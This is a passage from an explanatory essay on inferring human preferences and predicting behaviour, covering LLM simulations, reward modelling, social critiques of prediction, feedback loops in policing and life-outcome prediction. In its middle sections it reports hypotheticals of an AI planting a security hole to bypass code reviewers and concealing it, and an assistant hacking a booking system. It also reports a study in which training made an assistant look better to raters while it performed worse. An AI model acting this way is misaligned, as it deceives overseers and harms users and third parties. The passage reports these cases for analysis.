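The extra information did not help predict what people did with money. Participants also played five economic games, in which they decided, for instance, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28. The simulations' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29, however much information about the person they were given, while people repeating the games differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. A model specially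 trained on the participants' responses had an error of 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money and reputation are at stake. Someone who describes themselves as generous may still keep most of the money. Asking them more about generosity may make a simulation of them more confident without making it more accurate. The simulations were better at recovering stated preferences than at predicting choices, whereas a click log is weaker on stated preferences.

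Simulations can also look better than they are when the language model was trained on descriptions of the task. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The simulated twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. If so, the classic result shows that the model had learned what psychologists wrote about people, rather than that it could predict what these particular people would do.

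### Working out what a request leaves unsaid

An assistant usually has to infer specific preferences rather than a whole personality. A person who asks a household robot to "prepare an apple" may want it washed, cut or put in a particular place, and may not think to say so. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether AI models can learn such preferences from watching what someone does. Each model sees three examples of a person's behaviour in a simulated home and then receives a vague request in a different setting. The test covers 290 preferences, including where things belong and in what order to do chores.

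The researchers have since run the test on models from 2026. Three of them received written records of the behaviour, while Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video. The table shows how often each model correctly named the preference, with and without the three examples:

| Model | Where things go, with examples | Without | Order of tasks, with examples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 82% | 78% | 19% |
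| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 82% | 77% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 91% | 84% | 76% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | 63% | 32% | 52% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 named 82% of the preferences about where things go without having seen the person do anything. Common sense was enough, since most people keep milk in the fridge. Its score of 92% with examples is therefore weak evidence that it learned about the individual. The order in which someone does their chores is harder to guess, and examples raised the model's score on this from 19% to 78%. Because the new request involved a different room and different objects, the model couldn't just copy the person's movements and had to find a rule that applied to both situations.

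On this task, it is hard to maintain the sceptic's claim that these models learn only how people talk about aims. But the test treats whatever rule a person's behaviour follows as the person's preference, so a model would get full marks for inferring from the shopper's Friday purchases that they prefer margarine. It doesn't check whether a model could tell a preference from a bad habit, such as always leaving the milk out.

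For tasks about where things go, the models were worse at working out a preference than at following one. Each task took about sixteen steps, and Xu and colleagues counted how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to correct each plan. GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.07 corrections on average when it went straight from the examples to a plan, 2.41 when it had to state the preference first, and 0.14 when the researchers gave it the preference. It could therefore follow a given preference almost perfectly. It could also work out many preferences for itself, but often did so only when the prompt required it.

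An assistant could instead ask about every detail, but few people would want a robot that asked six questions about an apple. Suppose that a question costs the user 1 unit of annoyance and a wrong guess costs L. An assistant that is right with probability p should ask when

(1 − p) × L > 1

If the penalty for a wrong guess is 10, an assistant that is right 92% of the time should guess, since its expected penalty is 0.8. One that is right 78% of the time should ask, because its expected penalty for guessing is 2.2. If the penalty were 100, as it might be if the robot were throwing away papers, both should ask. This assumes that the user answers correctly and that the assistant knows how reliable its guesses are. Dragan argues that developers should reward models for seeking human oversight before making consequential decisions.

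### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

When Dragan began working on these problems in 2015, many people worried that machines would lack common sense. A robot cleaning a room might knock down a carefully built house of cards because it could not recognise that the cards mattered to anyone. By 2024, Google's Gemini could generate the answer that the owner would probably want the cards left alone.

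Dragan now worries more that a system may contain accurate information about what people want but act towards a different goal, because its developers trained it to. The developers may have no reliable way to extract that information and make it the goal.

Dragan gives the example of an AI system whose developers reward it for writing code changes that reviewers approve and deploy. The system may learn to get as many changes deployed as possible, which at first looks much like writing good code. If the developers later give it more access so that it can run experiments, the most effective way to pursue its goal may be to plant a security hole that lets it bypass the reviewers. A system that could devise this plan could probably also predict that the developers would object.

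Knowing this could make the system more dangerous. If it wrongly believed that people wanted endless changes to their code, it would have no reason to hide what it was doing, and they could correct it. If it knew that they would object, hiding its actions would help it reach its goal. This hypothetical example assumes that the system can pursue a goal competently in situations unlike its training. Dragan thinks the size of the risk depends mainly on this ability.

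One possible solution is to ask a language model what people want and use its answer as the target. Dragan finds this promising but warns that the answers can be inconsistent. In one test, Dragan asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives were too hard. The model answered no when asked for "yes or no" and an explanation, but yes when asked for only "yes or no".

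This reversal supports the sceptics, since a view about what is good for people should not depend on whether someone wants an explanation. But it was a single example from 2024, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that current models can use a preference well once the models have stated it. Their method changed only the prompt, however, and Dragan thinks the problem lies in what developers reward during training.

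### How ratings can reward the wrong thing

Developers often train assistants on human ratings, using a two-step method like the one Leike and colleagues described. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. The reward model usually relies on the noisy-choice formula, which assumes that raters make mistakes at random, but Dragan describes several ways in which their mistakes are systematic.

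Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant could say so, or it could break into the booking system and replace someone else's name with the user's. A user who sees only the confirmation will probably rate the second response higher, but would be appalled to learn how the assistant got the table. The assistant might also talk the user into wanting a different restaurant. Raters who don't know the subject may prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, and someone with an addiction may approve of a reply that encourages it even though they would like to quit.

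The obvious remedy is to show raters more of what the assistant did, but occasional checks may not be enough. Suppose that 30% of users approve when the assistant honestly reports that the restaurant is full. If it steals a table, 95% approve when they don't know and 5% when they do. If a share r of users find out, the average approval for stealing is

0.95 × (1 − r) + 0.05 × r = 0.95 − 0.9r

This falls below 0.3 only if r is greater than 0.72, so reviewers would have to expose nearly three-quarters of the thefts before honesty earned better ratings. They could check far less if a discovered theft counted for more than one bad rating. If each discovered theft scored −10, honesty would earn better ratings once reviewers caught about 6% of thefts.

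Dragan also reports a study by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere that used tasks with a known correct measure of success. Training on ratings made the assistant look better to human evaluators while its actual performance got worse. Its answers had become harder for people to evaluate.

A different problem arises when raters have seen too few cases. They may like an answer with one or two emojis, and the reward model may learn that more emojis are always better. It may also learn that a little persuasion is good but not that a lot is bad. Dragan suggests keeping the reward model uncertain about anything the ratings haven't covered. The system would then have no incentive to fill its answers with emojis, but it would still steal the table, because the ratings in that case are plentiful and consistently wrong.

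Recent work has found that post-training, the stage that turns language models into assistants, can make them less accurate models of people. This stage often includes training on ratings. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments to compare models before and after post-training. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families almost always predicted people's responses less well afterwards. The effect was small, but in the Qwen models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

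The loss was largest for language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite what a model had learned about human biases. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had a similar fault, since they used knowledge their human counterparts lacked and made more rational choices. An assistant that models people as more rational than they are may infer that the late-night viewer stays up because they want to.

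When Binz and colleagues gave the models details about participants, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, the predictions of individual responses hardly changed. Further training on human choices worked better. Centaur, a Llama model trained this way, predicted responses in experiments outside its training data better than the original Llama model, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Such training could help an assistant recognise that the viewer is likely to give in at half past eleven, but developers would still have to stop it from treating that prediction as an instruction to play the next video.

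## The claim that algorithms reproduce social structure instead of predicting

Tests of language models usually measure how closely a model's output matches what people say or choose. Several philosophers and social scientists warn that a close match can mislead. People's behaviour depends partly on the schools, employers, police forces and markets around them, so a model that predicts it may only be reproducing that social structure.

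### Five critics and where they part

*Predicting the past* (Innerarity, 2023) starts from the premise that machine-learning systems look for patterns in data and turn them into rules. Because the data all come from the past, Innerarity argues, "the only knowledge they produce has to do with the past". He accepts the method for natural disasters and says it is useful for shopping, credit and disease, but he objects to using it on people who may change. A program that scores someone's risk of committing a crime, for example, uses data on arrests and convictions, on whether the person is unemployed or has separated parents, and on what similar people did. Innerarity thinks such systems give too much weight to what people have done and too little to what they intend.

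In *Discriminating Data*, the media scholar Wendy Chun (2021) focuses more on how developers check their models. Chun argues that if the recorded past is racist and sexist, standard tests will count a model as correct only if it makes racist and sexist predictions. Chun also traces correlation, a statistical measure of how closely two quantities move together, to eugenicists who wanted to breed a "better" population. Chun worries that correlation makes the future agree with a past that somebody has selected, but does not think that its history taints every use of it.

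The sociologist Massimo Airoldi borrows the term "habitus" from Pierre Bourdieu, who used it for the lasting tastes, habits and expectations that people acquire from their position in society. People act on these dispositions and so help keep that society as it is. In a review of Airoldi's 2022 book *Machine Habitus*, Rödl explains the title term as the set of cultural dispositions that a machine-learning system picks up from data. In an interview, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society's *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Airoldi gave the example of a chatbot that artists had pushed around a multicultural neighbourhood of Rome on a stroller. It learned to talk from the people it met, and picked up the Italian spoken in that neighbourhood. Airoldi thinks that researchers who look only for bias miss this kind of learning, just as a sociologist who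 studied only people's prejudices would miss the rest of their culture.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror in *The AI Mirror* (2024). AI systems reflect the parts of human history that people wrote down and digitised, and the most common patterns are the easiest to see. Vallor fears that people who treat the reflection as guidance will carry on as before when they need to change.

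Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, objects to applying findings about a population to an individual. Research on smoking describes smokers as a group, but an insurer may use it to treat one smoker differently from other customers. A model might give a defendant a 65% chance of reoffending, but the court must either detain or release them. Mühlhoff calls this the "prediction gap", and says that a court which detains the defendant treats reoffending as certain.

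That last claim is too strong. Mühlhoff imagines an employer who rejects an applicant, Erin, because a model gives her a 20% chance of misusing drugs. If a good hire is worth 10 to the employer and a bad one costs 50, the expected value of hiring her is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

The employer rejects Erin even though it thinks she will probably be fine. If a bad hire cost only 30, the result would be +2 and the same forecast would get her the job. So the rejection depends on how much the employer thinks a mistake would cost, not on pretending to be certain. Mühlhoff is still right that Erin loses the job because of a bet about her that she may be unable to influence.

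Not all five deny that models predict. Mühlhoff describes machine learning as a culture that prizes predictive accuracy over explanation, and objects to what institutions do with the results. Chun's complaint about testing would no longer apply if developers had a fairer record to test against, but Innerarity's still would, because a fair record is also a record of the past. According to Rödl, Airoldi accepts that algorithms can transform existing tastes as well as preserve them, by nudging users towards things they would not otherwise have chosen.

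### The argument in premises

None of the critics states the argument in quite this form, but together they suggest it:

1. Records of what people do bear the marks of the institutions that made them.
2. Models fit those records.
3. Developers check the models against the same records, or against later ones made in the same way.
4. Institutions make decisions based on the models, and these decisions shape the next records.
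5. So a model's output continues an existing arrangement and does not foresee anything.

The first premise is often true, in two ways that Eidelson (2021) distinguishes in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. Sometimes the records are inaccurate. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offence, then anything more common among Black people will look like a sign of offending, even if it isn't. In other cases the records are accurate, but the facts they describe are unjust. For example, people with fewer opportunities fall behind on loans more often, on average. Better record-keeping would correct the first problem but not the second.

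Many of the misleading records are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one of interest. Ito, in *AI isn't a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror*, describes a program that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to score the risk to children reported to the authorities. Its data came mainly from public agencies, which create a record each time somebody applies for free or cheap services. Families who could pay for help privately left fewer records, so in the data the signs of a child in danger looked much like the signs of poverty. Innerarity mentions a Dutch welfare system that treated mistakes on forms as attempted fraud, although some applicants had only had trouble with the website.

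There is evidence against the second premise. If language models had absorbed the social structure of taste, as Airoldi's account suggests they might have, they should be able to predict roughly who likes what. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 2012 American survey in which 9,249 people said which of seventeen kinds of music they liked. They gave three language models each person's age, race, sex, education, income and type of area, and had them answer as that person sixty times in all. The simulated people liked more kinds of music than the real people did. The models also got wrong which tastes go together, linked taste to class in outdated ways, and caricatured differences of race and gender.

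The models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) are no longer current, and they had little information to work with. But the result counts against the claim that models simply reproduce social structure, because a caricature is an inaccurate copy. It may do more harm than an accurate one, but correcting it means fitting the models more closely to the records, which is what the other critics object to.

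A model fitted to past records can also be used to learn about the future. Astronomers use old observations to predict the date of the next eclipse, and the economists who studied Danish car owners used old choices to estimate the effects of an untried tax. People, too, have only past evidence to go on when they predict the future. Many social forecasts differ from eclipse predictions because acting on them can change the outcome. Innerarity makes this point himself when he contrasts policing with natural disasters.

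### Testing a model against the same arrests

Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 200 offences a month. The police have ten patrols, and each records five arrests a month in either district. For reasons nobody remembers, six patrols work in East and four in West, so the police record 30 arrests in East and 20 in West.

Developers now compare two models. One forecasts that 60% of recorded arrests will be in East, and the other, which happens to be right about offending, says 50%. On next month's records the first model has a squared error of zero. The second has an error of

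(0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01

and the developers discard it. This is Chun's point in miniature. In an interview, the Cogut Institute for the Humanities' *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, Chun says that models trained on a racist past are "not verified as correct unless they make racist predictions".

The premise holds only when the test uses the same flawed measure as the training data. A survey asking residents whether they had been victims of crime could reverse the conclusion about these two models. A bank's own accounts, however, record almost directly whether a borrower repaid.

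Even the bank has no repayment record for people it turned away. Mühlhoff argues that this kind of gap is common and lopsided. A court will probably hear about it if a defendant whom a model rated low risk is released and reoffends, but it can't find out that a defendant it detained as high risk would have stayed out of trouble. Employers similarly never see how the applicants they rejected would have done. When a model wrongly rates someone a bad risk, the mistake therefore goes unnoticed, and nobody retrains the model to avoid it.

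Mühlhoff uses this to explain a well-known finding about COMPAS, the program in Eric Loomis's case. The news organisation ProPublica followed 7,214 defendants in Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

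Missing feedback may contribute, but a difference like this can arise without it. Suppose that in two groups alike, 60% of the people a program rates high risk reoffend, and 30% of those it rates low risk. The program rates half of group A as high risk, but only a fifth of group B:

| Out of 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
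| Low risk, reoffend | 15 | 24 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 35 | 56 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 36% | 12.5% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 33% | 67% |

A rating means the same thing in both groups, yet the harmful mistakes fall mostly on group A. Eidelson points out that any program designed to be right as often as possible will produce such differences when the groups' outcomes differ. We can't tell from the numbers why more people in group A reoffend, or whether the police merely catch them more often.

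### How equal districts come to look unequal

The fourth premise says that decisions based on a model shape the next records. In East and West, this depends on how the police use the arrest figures. They might divide the patrols in proportion to last month's arrests, or they might move one patrol each month to wherever arrests were higher:

| Month | Patrols in proportion to arrests (East / West) | Arrests | One patrol moved each month (East / West) | Arrests |
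|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 4 | 30 / 20 | 6 / 4 | 30 / 20 |
| 2 | 6 / 4 | 30 / 20 | 7 / 3 | 35 / 15 |
| 3 | 6 / 4 | 30 / 20 | 8 / 2 | 40 / 10 |
| 4 | 6 / 4 | 30 / 20 | 9 / 1 | 45 / 5 |
| 5 | 6 / 4 | 30 / 20 | 10 / 0 | 50 / 0 |

Residents of the two districts commit the same number of offences throughout. Dividing the patrols in proportion preserves the original imbalance forever. Moving them one at a time increases the imbalance until West appears to have no crime.

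An analyst could have spotted the mistake in the first month by dividing arrests by patrols, which gives five arrests per patrol in both districts. By the fifth month this no longer works, because West has no patrols or arrests to divide.

Information from outside the loop also helps. Suppose residents of each district report another 25 offences a month, regardless of patrols. East then has 55 of the 100 recorded offences, so it gets five and a half patrols the next month (one patrol splits its time). East's share of recorded offences falls to 52.5%, then 51.25%, and the excess over 50% keeps halving each month.

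### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Innerarity writes that many predictions are right because they helped bring about what they predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes the outcomes it is meant to forecast.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data once people are acting on that model. The loss on an example z is ℓ(z; θ). A model θ* is performatively stable if

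θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

Here E means the average. Once θ* is in use, no other model fits the resulting data better, so retraining changes nothing. A model is performatively optimal if it is

the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In this case each candidate model faces the data that it would itself bring about.

In the example of the two districts, let θ be the forecast of East's share of recorded crime, and let g(θ) be the share that the police go on to record after dividing their patrols accordingly. With squared loss, a forecast is stable when g(θ) = θ. If only arrests count, then g(θ) = θ for every forecast. A forecast of 60% is stable, but so are 10% and 90%, and developers would see no error with any of them. If residents' reports count too, then

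g(θ) = 0.25 + 0.5θ

and the only stable forecast is 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining leads to a stable point as long as the data don't react too strongly to the model. In this example, a change of one percentage point in the forecast has to change the outcome by less than one point. With the reports included, it changes by half a point.

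Developers can therefore infer from stability that a model fits the conditions it has helped to create, but not whether it predicts offending correctly.

The difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one also matters. Take a student who has a 10% chance of failing an exam if the teacher says she is certain to pass, and a 90% chance if the teacher says she is certain to fail. In between, the chance rises steadily with the forecast:

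g(θ) = 0.1 + 0.8θ

Retraining would settle on a forecast of 50%, with an expected squared loss of 0.25. But a forecast of certain failure has an expected loss of only 0.1, because it comes true nine times in ten, and a forecast of certain success has the same expected loss. A designer who cared only about the loss, and who took the forecast's effects into account, would choose one of these two and have no reason to prefer the one that makes her likely to pass.

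Few real loops are as tight as these. Airoldi became interested in them through YouTube, which around 2015 treated two videos as related if many people watched both in one session. He had read that about 70% of views came from the related videos, so the recommendations were based on viewing that they had largely caused. That loop is less tight because viewers can ignore a recommendation or search for something else, while arrests in West enter the figures only if there is a patrol.

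### What studies of policing found

The best-known evidence for a loop in policing began with simulations. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied a published crime-forecasting algorithm to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few districts where most residents were poor and not white. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those districts and targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When the researchers added crimes to the records wherever the algorithm sent officers, its forecasts for those places rose further.

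Ensign, Friedler and colleagues then explained the mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They imagined an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district, and add another ball of that colour if they discover a crime. They proved that if one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its colour eventually fills almost the whole urn. Crimes that residents report weaken this effect but don't remove it. Their remedy gives a discovery less weight the more often the police visit the district, much like dividing arrests by patrols.

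Both studies show what could happen if police followed such a program. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where officers received maps made by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Two of the researchers had helped to found the company behind the algorithm. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm was no worse in this respect than the analysts it replaced. But the analysts also worked from crime records, so the trial can't show that either avoided reproducing the pattern in those records.

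Relying on victims' reports instead of arrests is not a complete answer. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey data from Bogotá to simulate a city in which victims in some districts reported crimes less often. The program underestimated crime in those districts and sent too few patrols. The same thing would happen in East and West if residents of West reported only 15 offences a month while those of East reported 25. The single stable forecast would then be

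θ = (50θ + 25) / 90, so θ = 62.5%

which is further from the truth than the 60% the police started with.

### Accurate forecasts of unjust outcomes

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. The model of East and West correctly forecast the next month's arrests every time. It was wrong only as a forecast of offending. People can foresee that a lasting social arrangement will continue, and their forecast is true if it does.

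Innerarity partly concedes this. He complains that predictions are "too often right" as well as too often mistaken, and one of his examples depends on a correct calculation. A program that analysed the *Titanic* disaster found that first-class passengers had the best chance of survival. He says it would be absurd to conclude that they should pay less for travel insurance. But first-class passengers did survive more often, so the absurdity is in how the figures are used. How reliably anyone can forecast an individual's life is a separate, empirical question.

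Eidelson takes the point further by imagining an employer who knows everything and always chooses the applicants who will do the job best. If earlier inequality has given white men better schooling and contacts, this employer will still choose disproportionately white men, and their success will help preserve that inequality. Eidelson considers this a serious objection to such hiring, and it doesn't depend on bad forecasts, because the employer never makes one. The critics could therefore drop their claim that models predict nothing and keep much of their case against relying on them.

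Deborah Hellman argues that the wrong lies in compounding injustice, which a decision-maker does by taking an earlier injustice or its effects as a reason to make the victim still worse off. Suppose two people with few savings apply for loans. One had an employer who underpaid her because of her race, and the other lost his money gambling. If the lender turns them both down for having too little saved, Hellman would say it wrongs the first applicant in a way it does not wrong the second.

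Eidelson rejects this explanation. He thinks such decisions matter because of their combined future effect on inequalities between groups, not because of how one applicant came to have few savings. Inequality that follows racial lines is especially harmful, he argues, because employers begin to use race as a guide to skill, disadvantage concentrates in isolated neighbourhoods, and stigma makes the public less willing to help. A lender applying Hellman's view would need to know something about what caused each applicant's position, which a bank's records rarely contain, while a lender applying Eidelson's would need to estimate how a lending policy will affect the gap between groups.

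### Changing the target, the use or the decision-maker

A model can forecast accurately and still have bad effects if its designers chose the wrong thing to forecast. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. The program forecast how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as needing less help. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The designers could have chosen a better target and still trained the program on past records.

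The same forecast can also be used for different purposes. Allegheny County's score might lead a case worker to take a child away from a mother who can't afford nappies, or to bring the mother nappies. Ito wants researchers to study what causes people to miss court dates or neglect their children, so that governments can address those causes.

Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, doubts that such repairs will achieve much, because large technology companies own the means of building algorithms and build them for profit. The hospital study is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because changing only the target would have made a large difference, although someone with the authority to change it would have had to want to.

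Defenders of algorithms also point out that human decision-makers learn from the same past. Amazon's hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "woman" because it had learned from the company's own hiring decisions. Eidelson cites research in which algorithms predicted which defendants would flee before trial better than judges did, partly because judges gave too much weight to the current charge. But judges have different prejudices, so a defendant who does badly with one may do better with another, whereas a program that every court uses repeats the same mistake everywhere.

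*Technohybridism* (2026) describes a similar effect in official writing. Organisations use the same few language models, and the models' phrases become standard more through habit than through anyone's judgement. But people who never learned official language can also use the models to write complaints and applications, which reduces an old inequality.

Chun also argues that a biased model can be useful. Instead of scrapping its hiring tool, Amazon could have treated it as evidence of discrimination in its past hiring. Chun compares this to climate models, which show the most probable future so that people can avoid it. The comparison is good, but it counts against the idea that such models predict nothing, because a climate model with no predictive value would give nobody a reason to cut emissions.

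Finally, designers can build systems to explore. The police could send one of their ten patrols to a district chosen at random, accepting a few missed arrests to get data on places they would otherwise ignore. Reigeluth (2023), in *Play It Again*, argues that people too often judge machine learning as automation, which should do a fixed job without error, and overlook its long history in game-playing, where the outcome is partly unpredictable. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. It could do this because the rules of Go determine who has won. A police force or an employer has no such rule for judging whether it has done well, so exploring gives it better data, but it still has to decide what to aim for.

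### When people choose from unequal options

The social critics also raise a problem for anyone who wants to infer people's intentions from what they do. Suppose that two school-leavers, Maya and Nora, both value a career in accountancy at 10 and a warehouse job at 4. Either of them could start at the warehouse tomorrow. Maya thinks she has an 80% chance of an accountancy place. Nora puts her chance at 30%, because local firms seldom take people from her district. If each can make only one application, and a failed one is worth nothing, they compare

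Maya: 0.8 × 10 = 8 with 4

Nora: 0.3 × 10 = 3 with 4

Maya and Nora want the same thing, but Maya applies to an accounting firm and Nora to a warehouse. A job site that assumed people want the jobs they apply for would show Nora more warehouse jobs. If it also grouped users by district, it would show warehouse jobs to her neighbours too. Some of them would apply, and their applications would seem to confirm the pattern.

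Nora is much like Tony, who ate at his second-choice restaurant because he thought his favourite was closed. An observer who knew what she believed about her chances could correct for that belief. If the warehouse is worth 4 to her, the observer could then conclude from her application only that accountancy is worth less than 13.3, so she could still want accountancy three times as much as the warehouse.

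The correction fails if Nora's wants have changed to suit her chances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. After a few years at the warehouse, Nora may value accountancy at only 3. She would make the same application as before, but for a different reason. An observer could still detect the change by offering her a guaranteed place, which she would once have accepted but would now refuse.

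Eidelson describes how this might happen to a whole group. People who expect employers to judge them by their race may lower their aspirations and not acquire skills they think will go unrewarded. Employers then find fewer skilled applicants in that group and feel they were right. A model fitted to the results could be correct about who will apply for what, and even what the applicants now want.

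Whether a helper should act on such a want is a normative question, and collecting more data on Nora's behaviour won't settle it. Dismissing every want that people have adapted to their circumstances would be a mistake. Someone who loses the use of their legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has adapted too, and few people would call the new enthusiasm false. Elster distinguished wants that change without a person noticing from wants that a person deliberately reshapes.

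One reasonable test is whether Nora would keep her preference after learning how she came to have it and having a real chance at the alternative. Innerarity thinks citizens of a democracy must be able to question both their own preferences and those that others presume they have. A job site could help a little by showing Nora accountancy places along with warehouse jobs and letting her correct its guesses about her. It would also have to persuade some local firms to take her application seriously.

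## How well individual lives can be predicted

Suppose that every year 20 of a school's 100 oldest pupils drop out. The head can plan next year's classes from that rate alone. But to offer tutoring to the pupils who would otherwise leave, she has to work out who they are. A model fitted to earlier years gives each pupil one of two forecasts:

| Forecast risk of dropping out | Pupils | Drop out | Stay |
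|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The model is well calibrated, which means that 10% of the pupils it rates at 10% drop out, and 60% of those it rates at 60%. It also correctly predicts the total number of dropouts. But if the head treats the 20 pupils rated at 60% as future dropouts, she will be wrong about eight of them, and eight other pupils she didn't expect to leave will drop out.

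Researchers often score such forecasts with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who gives everybody the average. Forecasting 20% for every pupil produces a total error of

20 × (1 − 0.2)² + 80 × (0 − 0.2)² = 16

The model's total is 12, so

R² = 1 − 12/16 = 0.25

A perfect model would score 1, and one that did no better than the average would score 0.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

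In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited researchers to find out how well anyone could predict the lives of American families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the results. The data came from a study of families in large cities, many with unmarried parents, that had followed each family since the birth of a child around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents, and later the children and their teachers, and had visited homes to test the children's vocabulary and observe the neighbourhood. By the time the children were nine, the study had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

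The researchers had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the household had been evicted, whether it had faced material hardship such as going without food or a doctor, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The organisers released the answers for half of the families and used the rest for scoring. They received 457 applications, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

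The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The team that did best on grades, grit and job loss reported in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2019) that its predictions were at most 20% better than predicting the average. Because R² is based on squared errors, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth (√0.8 is about 0.89).

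The result for eviction was even weaker. According to *The InterModel Vigorish*, an article on how to score yes-or-no predictions, 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. If a model is well calibrated, an R² of 0.05 means that its average predicted chance of eviction was about 11% for families who were evicted and 6% for those who were not.

The organisers also made a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This model was only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others. Thousands of further details about a family's history therefore added little predictive accuracy.

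Salganik told the interviewers Maffeo and Rudin that the results had really surprised him, and that he must previously have thought machine learning was "somehow magic". The results are hard to blame on the teams' methods, because the teams used very different techniques, yet for every outcome even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth.

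Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organisers had happened to choose six unusually unpredictable outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, they predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The chosen model's median gain in R² over a model that used a single earlier variable was 0.01.

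Some outcomes were much more predictable:

| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² with one earlier variable |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Main carer has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Even the large gain for height came from a simple addition. The single variable was the child's sex, and adding the child's height at nine, relative to other children, raised the score to 0.62. The outcomes these models predicted well were mostly ones that tend to persist. Outcomes about parents were also easier to predict than outcomes about the teenagers (a median of 0.11 against 0.02), perhaps because adults' lives are more settled.

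Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on half of the families and predicted six years ahead. Predictions could be more accurate with a newer method, a larger sample or a shorter horizon, such as one month.

### What happened to Bella and Charles

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They focused on grades and deliberately chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. They held 114 interviews with 73 people. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's grades or the prediction, so neither could influence the questions.

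They divide a model's error into two parts. If X stands for everything the model knows about a person, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the forecast, then

average of (Y − f(X))² = average variance of Y among people with the same X + average of (f(X) − mean of Y given X)²

The first part, "irreducible error", arises because people who look identical in the data go on to have different lives. The second, "learning error", arises because the model's estimate of the average for such people is wrong. A head teacher who forecast 20% for all 100 pupils would have a total error of 16. If she knew only which of the two risk groups each pupil was in, 12 would be irreducible error and the other 4 would be learning error, which the model in the table removes.

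Error is irreducible only for a given set of data, and the interviews suggested several reasons for it. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood and married parents with steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Her father died after she was nine, so data collected at that age could not have included his death.

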